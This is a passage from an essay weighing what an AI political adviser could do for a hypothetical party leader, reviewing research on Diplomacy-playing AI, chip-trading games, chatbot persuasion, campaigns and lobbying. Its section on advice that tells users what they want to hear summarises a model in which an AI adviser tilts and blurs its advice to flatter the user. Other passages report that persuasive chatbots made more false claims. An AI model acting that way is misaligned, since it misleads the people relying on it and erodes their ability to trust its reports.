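A Diplomacy player never has to persuade her own side. If France's player orders a fleet to Belgium, the fleet follows the order, but Holt's members can vote down a coalition deal he has already agreed to. Promises are therefore easier to keep in the game than in politics. The game also removes one of Dekker's best opportunities, because no player can talk French armies into changing sides, and her plan for the housing bill depends on getting members of another party to do roughly that.

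Cicero's league also hid the players' names, and its games lasted about two hours, so a player who betrayed someone one evening could start afresh with the same person the next. Within a game, Cicero did not consider how a message might affect a relationship in later turns. Its excuse about missed messages would soon stop working in a parliament where the same people meet every week for years and tell each other what they have heard.

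Diplomacy players also compete for only one kind of prize, supply centres. There are always 34, so every centre one player gains is one that nobody else can have. Dekker can trade Holt a shipyard for a railway and leave both better off, but Diplomacy players have no second kind of prize to trade. The game's rewards also affect how willing players are to settle. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game that awarded three points for a win and one for a draw, AI models accepted only one of 14 peace offers.

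Because only one player can win Diplomacy outright, a player who wants to win must eventually betray any allies. Coalition partners, however, can govern together for four years and both gain seats at the next election. An adviser that had learned politics from Diplomacy might be very good at choosing when Dekker should betray Holt, but much worse at noticing that Dekker would do better to keep him as a partner.

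## What is lost when a person must act on the advice

Cicero chose its own moves and sent its own messages, and GPT-5 wrote its own offers to the business students. Dekker has to carry out her adviser's suggestions herself, so she may not get the full benefit of its skill.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, came close to measuring this loss by having the same model both advise people and act without them. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player had a different, private valuation of the chips. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined.

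Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. As an adviser, the model recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players could decline the help on any turn.

The table compares these groups with groups that played without AI in an earlier experiment. Surplus is a percentage of the largest total gain the group could have made, and the groups without AI averaged 53.7%.

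| Help available | Change in group's surplus (pp) | *p* | *p*, adjusted | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 19% |

People liked the adviser best, but only the delegate seemed to help, and the evidence for that is weak. Three comparisons give three chances of a lucky result, and correcting for this raises the delegate's *p*-value from 0.03 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adviser's true effect could be anywhere from about −7 to +8 points.

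### Why the advice did so little

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the loss to a "human filter". Players asked the adviser for about 55% of their proposals and left about 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so roughly 39% of all proposals in these games came unaltered from the model. When players changed a suggestion, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of users revised an offer after receiving its comments, and users kept their initial decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

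The filter probably explains only part of the difference. Accepted offers made using AI created almost as much value per trade in the adviser games as in the delegate games (3.20 and 3.29 points), and their number was nearly the same. Most of the difference came from offers that people wrote without help, which created 3.11 points per trade in the delegate games and only 2.68 in the adviser games.

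Perhaps the delegates' good offers taught the other players to make better ones, or perhaps skilled players preferred trading by hand to using a delegate they couldn't overrule. Luck may also have played a part. When the model played all three seats in simulations, it achieved 59.5% of the possible surplus. The delegate groups achieved about 62%, even though people wrote half the proposals.

The conditions also made the advice harder to use. Players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the model, and nobody had told them that it traded better than most people. Dekker can think over a proposal for a weekend, and she will know how good her adviser's past advice was. But she mainly wants a larger share for herself, and a larger surplus for the group doesn't guarantee that. In the delegate games, players who never used AI for their proposals gained slightly more than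 those who did.

We estimated that Dekker's share would rise from 35 points to about 38 if she bargained as well as GPT-5, but this assumed that she lost nothing by acting on advice. If she kept only 39% of the improvement, as a crude reading of the chip game suggests, she would get about 36 points.

### AI against champion debaters

Trading chips takes calculation but little talking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with the changes after a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. The study used six AI models, the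 newest being Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

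| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI.

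The coaching resembles what Dekker might do before a meeting. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation.

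After eight hours of training with a more persuasive AI, some of the world's best debaters became only about 1.0 point more persuasive, a change that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. However, this was training rather than advice on a specific case. The debaters could not consult the AI during a conversation or ask it how to persuade a particular person.

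### An advantage in volume

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Under those limits, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

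Slowing the AI cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a significant advantage. The number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. These correlations don't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, but together with the results from the slowed AI, they make it likely.

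An advantage of this kind may be lost when a person has to act on the AI's advice. Dekker can't memorise 37 facts, choose among them as Holt raises objections, and deliver them in a quarter of an hour without sounding as if she is reciting them. She could have memorised a single perfect argument on the way to the meeting, if that were how the AI had won.

The experiment may exaggerate this difficulty, because people talk faster than they type. At a typical 150 words a minute, Dekker could say about 1,050 words if she spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation. That is three times what the slowed AI wrote, and a little over half of what the AI wrote at full speed. She can also avoid speaking by copying her adviser's letter word for word and sending it to Holt. The system has still only advised her, but nothing is lost. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent this. In a text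 conversation, though, Holt might become suspicious if she replied instantly with 300 well-sourced words.

Holt is also harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, who were strangers to their persuaders. AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, and a party leader presumably knows far more than either group. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians and negotiators might do better than the persuaders they tested, and that people may respond differently to someone they already trust.

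### Donations and fading effects

The fourth experiment measured what people did with their own money. After a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, while Claude increased them by 21.3 pence. These stakes are much smaller than those facing a member of parliament who must risk her career over a housing bill.

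The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Fading would matter a great deal to Dekker if she needed a waverer's support for years, but not if the vote was two days after she persuaded them.

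### Choosing whom to persuade

None of these experiments tested whether an adviser can choose the right person to approach or the right time, because the researchers assigned the conversations. Nobody had to decide whether a conversation was worth having.

Suppose Dekker has time to see only three of her nine waverers. Three each have a 20% chance of defecting if she asks, three each have a 10% chance, and three would never defect. If she picks at random, she can expect 0.3 defections. Becoming 30% more persuasive would raise this to 0.39. Picking the three most likely to defect would raise it to 0.6, even if she were no more persuasive than before.

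Advice of this kind is short, and Dekker doesn't have to perform it, so much less of it should be lost. But a good party whip may already know which three members to see, so the adviser helps only if it knows the members better than he does.

### Diplomacy players with an adviser

The board game Diplomacy has provided a more direct test, because advice there can concern moves as well as messages. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned Cicero into an adviser. The system computed what it would have done in a player's position and showed this to the player as a suggestion. DARPA, the American military's research agency, supported the work. Forty-one people took part in twelve games, some of them experienced and others new to Diplomacy. On each turn, the researchers randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages,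 both or neither.

| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Suggested moves seemed to help players slightly, and to help more when combined with suggested messages. Messages alone seemed to make players do worse. Players without advice did worse by about 0.05 supply centres per turn, or roughly one centre over twenty turns. These effects are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that Cicero was much better at tactics than at communicating.

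Novices gained the most from the advice. They received both kinds in five games, and in four of those they finished with more supply centres than they started with. Beginners usually lose ground or drop out early against experienced opponents.

Cicero itself still won eight of the twelve games. If each of the 41 people filled one seat, people as skilled as Cicero would have won about six games, but these people won at most four. In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran without advice, people also won at most four, when equally skilled people would have won about ten. Advice may therefore have closed part of the gap between people and Cicero, but the two sets of games had different players and there were too few games to be confident.

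The acceptance rates understate the adviser's influence, since players often reworded its messages or took only some of its moves. Players also had good reasons to reject some suggestions. In one game, Russia demanded an explanation after the player running Italy captured Warsaw from it. The adviser proposed evasive replies, but the player ignored them, asked Turkey to help defend Warsaw, and held it. When players wanted an alliance, the adviser sometimes recommended attacking the intended ally, because its suggestions were based on what Cicero would do rather than on the player's goals.

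The reluctance that experienced players show, and that Zijlstra felt about Diplodocus's opening, is a bigger problem for Dekker, who has been in politics for years. She also has to persuade her colleagues. *AI as Strategist*, an economics paper with the same title as Mazarr's study, models this problem within organisations. It assumes that people find AI credible where there is plenty of data but less so where decisions depend on judgment. Under that assumption, an AI strategist needs little formal authority for people to follow its advice on data-rich decisions, but more on matters of judgment. Dekker's party would probably accept the adviser's forecast of a vote, but not its recommendation to abandon a partner of ten years.

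A warning about somebody else's lie may be easier to use, because the user only has to be careful. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a tool that examines proposals in Diplomacy. It uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to calculate three things:

- how much the player would gain by agreeing, if the other side kept its promise;
- how much worse off the player would be if she agreed and the other side broke it;
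- how much the other side would gain by tricking her into agreeing.

Suppose Holt offers to support Dekker's housing bill next month if she votes for his budget today. The bill is worth a lot to her, but once he has his budget he will have less reason to keep his promise, and if he changes his mind she gets nothing. She should therefore ask him to vote first, or at least to promise in public.

The researchers combined these numbers with the wording of the messages and tested the tool on 1,000 messages from games between people, of which 80 were lies. When it flagged a message as a lie, it was right 95% of the time. Llama 3.1, a small general-purpose language model, flagged nearly half the messages, and about 15% of those flags were right. The 95% figure doesn't mean that the tool caught most of the lies. The test also used recorded games, so nobody had to decide whether to act on a warning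 about a friend.

### Advice that tells users what they want to hear

Dekker can also lose by following her adviser too faithfully. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than its user and whose objective is both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

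An experienced user can correct for a predictable bias. If the adviser always adds five votes to its forecast, Dekker can subtract five. But in the model, the AI also makes its answers depend less on the facts. If it says "you should just about win" whether she has 74 votes or 78, she can't work out which it is. Even users who recognise the flattery therefore learn less than they would from a blunt adviser. Users who don't recognise it mistake agreement for information, and their beliefs move closer to what they hope is true.

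The distortion is worst when the user's hopes and expectations differ, as when a leader badly wants nine members to defect but suspects that they won't. Better-informed users get franker advice, which favours politicians who already have good sources. These claims come from a theory of how such an adviser would behave, not from measurements of any existing system. Dekker's staff could test them by asking the same question several times, varying what the questioner claims to hope and to expect, and seeing how much the answer changes.

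Officials already use AI in ways that can cause this problem. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, said that AI helps in preparing for international talks. He described asking a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and argue for that position better (the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев*, 2026). He added that people must always check the results. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) said it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently described discussing Russia with Grok, an American one.

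A model is well suited to drafting, because the other side receives a clause exactly as the model wrote it. But in his second question, Dmitriev asks for a text that his own side will like better. A negotiator who keeps asking for that may end up with an excellent statement of Russia's position that the other government has no reason to sign. He would probably learn more by asking the model to play the other government and explain why it would refuse.

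## How much strategy and persuasion can move an election

Dekker's seats give her bargaining power, so an adviser that won her more votes would help her in every negotiation after the election. But she will never meet most voters, and many of them pay little attention to politics.

### What campaigns achieve without AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, including nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mails, phones or visits randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters the campaign left alone. The best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, but they had less evidence about it.

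Rival campaigns didn't know which voters the experimenters had picked, so they can't have produced this result by aiming replies at those voters and cancelling the effect. Kalla and Broockman think that most Americans choose by party label, and that by the last weeks of a campaign they have also heard all the arguments they will remember. Contact did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label. It also seemed to persuade voters many months before a general election, but that effect faded before anyone voted.

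Dekker's country has several parties, and some voters may like two of them about equally. She may therefore find voters easier to persuade than an American candidate would, though none of the 49 experiments tested this.

An adviser could also help by finding unusually good messages. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues studied survey tests of 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. Seeing one advertisement immediately increased support for the candidate by an average of 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race and 1.2 in other 2020 races. The standard deviations across advertisements, as corrected in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, were 1.4, 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively, or roughly half the average effect.

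If Dekker had five advertisements that varied this much, the best would typically be about 60% more effective than an average one. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in real campaigns are about a hundredth of those in surveys. An effect of 1.5 points in a survey would therefore become 0.015 points, or 15 voters in every 100,000.

She would also have to know which advertisement was best. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign that the messenger or tone of a presidential advertisement made much difference, and Hewitt and colleagues found that features that predicted an advertisement's success in one election often didn't in another. Experience doesn't seem to help much. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance when they judged 172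 messages.

Campaigns can test their advertisements on voters instead, but tests cost money. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, campaigns did best by spending 10–13% of their media budget on testing, and rich campaigns paid about $50 less per vote than small ones. An adviser would not need to be brilliant to pick advertisements better than the professionals do. If it could pick the best one just by reading the scripts, Dekker would get some of the benefit of testing without the expense.

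### Chatbots as campaigners

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants chatted with an AI model that argued for one of the two main candidates. The table shows how many more people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to a chatbot arguing for that candidate than after talking to one arguing for the rival.

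| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated votes (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the votes one chatbot won for its candidate with the votes the other chatbot took away from that candidate, so it is larger than the effect of either chatbot alone. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller gains: 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The American effects may have been the smallest because most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump.

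Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which they think shifts vote choice by less than one point. They add that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to emphasise facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Vargiu and Nai report that a version using every effective technique at once could shift opinion by 16 points, but also made more false claims.

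Giving the model personal information about the other person added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This helps Dekker, because printing one good leaflet is much easier than printing a million different ones.

The British study also tested whether an AI model can predict what will persuade people. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to estimate how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of the open models but only about 0.6 points to that of the commercial ones. So AI can learn to judge how persuasive a message will be, which professionals do badly,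 but this adds little when all the drafts are already good.

Newer chatbots have become more persuasive than campaign videos. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in a survey experiment that the two were about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with models from mid-2025. The chatbots increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition by 20 points, while a short video of a human advocate increased it by 13.5. These effects are much larger than those on votes in the American presidential election, probably because most people have weaker views about tuition rules than about presidents.

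### From opinions to actions

An opinion helps a campaign only if somebody acts on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. A conversation with an AI that urged them to sign raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a non-political conversation.

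The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, emphasising facts about the issue was one of the best of eight approaches for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that let the model combine all the techniques. Across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible.

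The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and got signatures mainly from those who already supported it. Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the United States, where chatbots made supporters of the candidate they promoted say they were more likely to vote but had no clear effect on the turnout of the other side's supporters. Dekker's adviser would therefore need separate plans for winning over Holt's voters and getting her own voters to the polls. Kalla and Broockman point out in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates* that a new voter adds one vote to a candidate's margin, while a voter who switches from the opponent adds two.

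Participants could sign a petition in about a minute, right after the conversation ended. Voting takes more effort and may come weeks after the conversation.

### Getting voters to listen

Most participants in these experiments were paid, but few voters would choose to spend ten minutes discussing housing policy with a party's chatbot. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how many would by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. They spent $200 and got 55 conversations. When they offered people $1 each, 73 of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages.

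At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, a number equal to 0.04% of those who saw it. Campaigns can also start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that campaigns already use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

Chen and colleagues estimated that each vote gained costs $48–74 with chatbots, depending on how the campaign finds people to talk to, and $100 with video advertising. But they assumed that a chatbot keeps its whole effect in the real world, while a video keeps only 1% of the effect measured in surveys, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted.

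If videos kept 14% of their effect, the median expert's figure, they would cost about $7 per vote. If they instead cost $100 per vote, chatbots would be cheaper only if the chatbots kept more than about half to three quarters of their own effect. Nobody knows whether they would, so it's unclear which method is cheaper.

People may also resent campaigning by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People found contact by AI less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. They rated contact that openly aimed to persuade about as badly. But they were judging descriptions, and a chatbot may still persuade someone who disapproves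 of it. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that said they were AI were just as persuasive as those that claimed to be human.

Rivals can also warn voters about AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning roughly halved the change in people's opinions. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. But according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

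Dekker can avoid some of these problems by publishing a leaflet under her own name. An advice-only AI would leave the talking to her and her volunteers, but it could write the leaflet. In the British study of 707 issues, a 200-word message written by AI moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as a conversation. A leaflet therefore keeps much of the effect of a conversation, as long as people read it.

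### From switched votes to seats

Suppose a million people vote in a race between Dekker and one opponent. Her campaign reaches 10% of them, and 3% of those voters switch to her. She gains 3,000 votes and her opponent loses 3,000, so the margin moves by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. If two thirds of the effect fades before election day, as it did within a month in the American experiment, only 0.2 points remain.

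How much an extra 0.6 points helps Dekker depends on how close the race is. If her margin would otherwise be equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point defeat and a ten-point victory, the extra 0.6 points would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 53%. To raise it to 60%, she would need to move the margin by two points, which would require reaching a third of all voters if they switched at the same rate.

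In a national election that shares out 150 seats in proportion to votes, 3,000 extra votes in every million would amount to less than half a seat. But even one seat can matter a great deal if a rival party would lose its majority without it.

None of these studies measured whether AI changed the result of a real election. The results of the American midterms in November 2026 can't settle the question on their own, because candidates chose whether to use AI, and those who used it most may also have had more money or closer races. A campaign could learn much more by choosing at random which voters its AI contacts and comparing their turnout and stated votes with those of the voters it left alone.

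### Positions, candidates and targets

A campaign makes some of its most important decisions before it writes any messages. Kalla and Broockman stress that their finding of no effect applies only to contact and advertising. It does not measure how much a party could gain by changing its policies, choosing a better candidate or getting better media coverage.

A simple model shows why these choices might matter more. In it, voters' preferred tax rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates. If Dekker stands at 30 and her opponent at 60, she gets everyone below 45, or 45% of the vote. If she moves to 40, she gets 50%. The move changes the margin by ten points, many times more than the leaflets did.

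Real voters also care about other issues and may not believe that she has changed her mind, and her own members might rebel. An adviser could estimate all of this before she announced anything. But the estimates would be hard to check, because researchers can't randomly assign tax policies to parties in national elections the way they can randomly choose who gets a leaflet.

Researchers have better evidence on choosing which voters to approach. Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation affiliated with the American labour movement, whose canvassers first visited voters in an experiment early in the campaign. The organisation then concentrated on the groups that had changed their minds in the experiment. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. In a Senate race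 in another state, the targeted conversations produced 9.3 votes per 100.

These are large gains for a campaign with the same volunteers and doors to knock on. But they come from two favourable cases, and the method found persuadable groups only in some elections. Average results can also obscure such groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but did affect turnout in particular groups.

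Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who shared its view, then sent them a mailer saying that the sitting senator did not. This changed some votes. The tactic required an opponent who disagreed with many of his own supporters on something they cared about, and a way to identify those supporters. Dekker's adviser could search Holt's voting record for a similar mismatch, such as a vote his rural supporters never heard about to close rural clinics. Dekker could then raise the issue herself, so this kind of advice would lose little of its effect by relying on her to deliver it.

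Better timing is less promising, because early persuasion fades and the same methods usually stop working as the election approaches. The most useful advice might be to spend the early months finding out who can be persuaded rather than trying to persuade everyone.

### When both sides have an adviser

In the tax example, Dekker's opponent can move too. If both advisers recommend the middle of the scale, both candidates end up at 50 and split the vote evenly. Dekker does better than the 45% she started with, but she has no advantage over her opponent. If she took no advice while her opponent moved closer to her, from 60 to 40, she would get only 35%.

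Persuasion may cancel out in a similar way. Each participant in Lin and colleagues' experiments talked to only one side's chatbot, but voters in a real campaign would hear from both sides. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which each side's framing of an issue had less effect, and often none, when people heard both sides.

A better model would still give one side some advantage. In the tuition experiment, the most persuasive chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4, moved opinion by 22.4 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. If each side's chatbot reached a tenth of voters, the side with the better one would gain about 0.36 points more across the electorate, before any fading. The other side could make up the difference by reaching 12% of voters instead of 10%. With similar models on both sides, money and volunteers could therefore matter more than the quality of the AI.

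Exclusive access also looks hard to keep. In the British study, training a model to choose the most persuasive reply raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A rival party could run such a model on a laptop, but it would need data from many conversations for the training.

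Dekker would probably gain most in the first election in which she had a good adviser and her rivals didn't. Afterwards, her rivals could read her leaflets, see which districts she had visited, study how her policies had changed, and copy whatever had worked in time for the next election.

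## What lobbying money and access buy

After Dekker wins seats, she still has to get laws passed. Companies and pressure groups want laws too, and they pay lobbyists to tell them whom to see, when, and what to say. Lobbying is the closest thing we have to a market in political advice, so its returns give some idea of what superhuman advice might earn.

A lobbyist may get a client a hearing with an official, a change in a law's details (such as a tax break for one industry), or a change in its direction, such as whether it passes. Spending on lobbying might secure many hearings but rarely determine whether a law passes.

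### Why donors give so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American politics attracted so little money. If donations could buy policies worth billions, donors should have been competing to give more. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained. Candidates, parties and other organisations spent $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year.

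In one striking case, $192,000 in donations from the sugar industry changed an estimated 64 votes in the House of Representatives in 1985. By that estimate, the donations saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar donated.

If such bargains were common, companies would rush to buy them. But 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which companies and unions pass their members' donations to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

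Ansolabehere and colleagues also surveyed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. Their own analysis used the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, gave House members for voting its way between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30. When they compared members only with their own records in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

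Money seems to go mostly to politicians who already agree with the donor. Ansolabehere and colleagues think people give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about it and can afford to. The average individual donor gave about $115, which is unlikely to have bought a favour.

Donations are only a small part of what interest groups spend, however. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues estimated in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) that interest groups spent about $2 billion a year lobbying the federal government and donated about $500 million every two years, so lobbying cost about eight times as much. Floor votes are also public, and a member who won't change hers for a donor might still change a line of a bill in committee.

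### Getting a hearing

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get meetings more easily. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that these people were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

Senior officials made themselves available to donors three to four times as often as to constituents. Still, only 12.5% of offices offered donors a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% for constituents. These percentages represent only about a dozen offices in all, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But because the organisation chose at random which offices to tell that they would be meeting donors, the difference can't be due to donors being better connected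 or better at asking. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman pointed out that these donors were ordinary people, and that big donors presumably get in much more easily.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no such advantage for donors when they sent public records requests to local governments in five American states. The two results are compatible because the law requires officials to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

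*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* explains that a meeting is valuable mainly for what it can lead to, starting with a say in how a committee drafts and amends a bill. Legislators need electoral support and useful information about policy, and they favour visitors who bring either.

An adviser can therefore help someone without money to get a hearing. A tenants' group could bring a member of parliament an estimate, which no lobbyist had calculated, of what the housing bill would do to rents in the member's district. The advantage would shrink once the member's staff could get the same estimate from their own AI. Dekker needs this help less, since most members will already take a party leader's call.

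### Contacts and expertise

A brilliant AI that only gives advice could replace lobbyists if they mainly sell expertise, but it would be a poor substitute if they mainly sell contacts, because it has no personal relationships with officials.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of a lobbyist's contacts from the value of their policy knowledge. It studies lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact but knows as much about policy as before. These lobbyists' revenue fell immediately by 24% and did not recover, and the drop was larger for more senior senators. According to a passage quoted in *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the drop also appeared in a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, so it is unlikely that clients were just leaving lobbyists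 whose senators were already in decline.

The other 76% of the revenue can't all be payment for expertise, because someone who has worked in the Senate usually knows more than one senator. Contacts also seem valuable when nobody declares them. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10–20% after they hired former congressional officials who did not register as lobbyists.

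Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that when politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch issues with them. A lobbyist who moves from health to defence to follow a politician is probably not selling deep knowledge of health. Expertise also had some value, since even politicians of the opposing party listened to one group of experts. But connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did, and in the paper's 2011 version the pay premium for connections was considerably larger than the premium for expertise.

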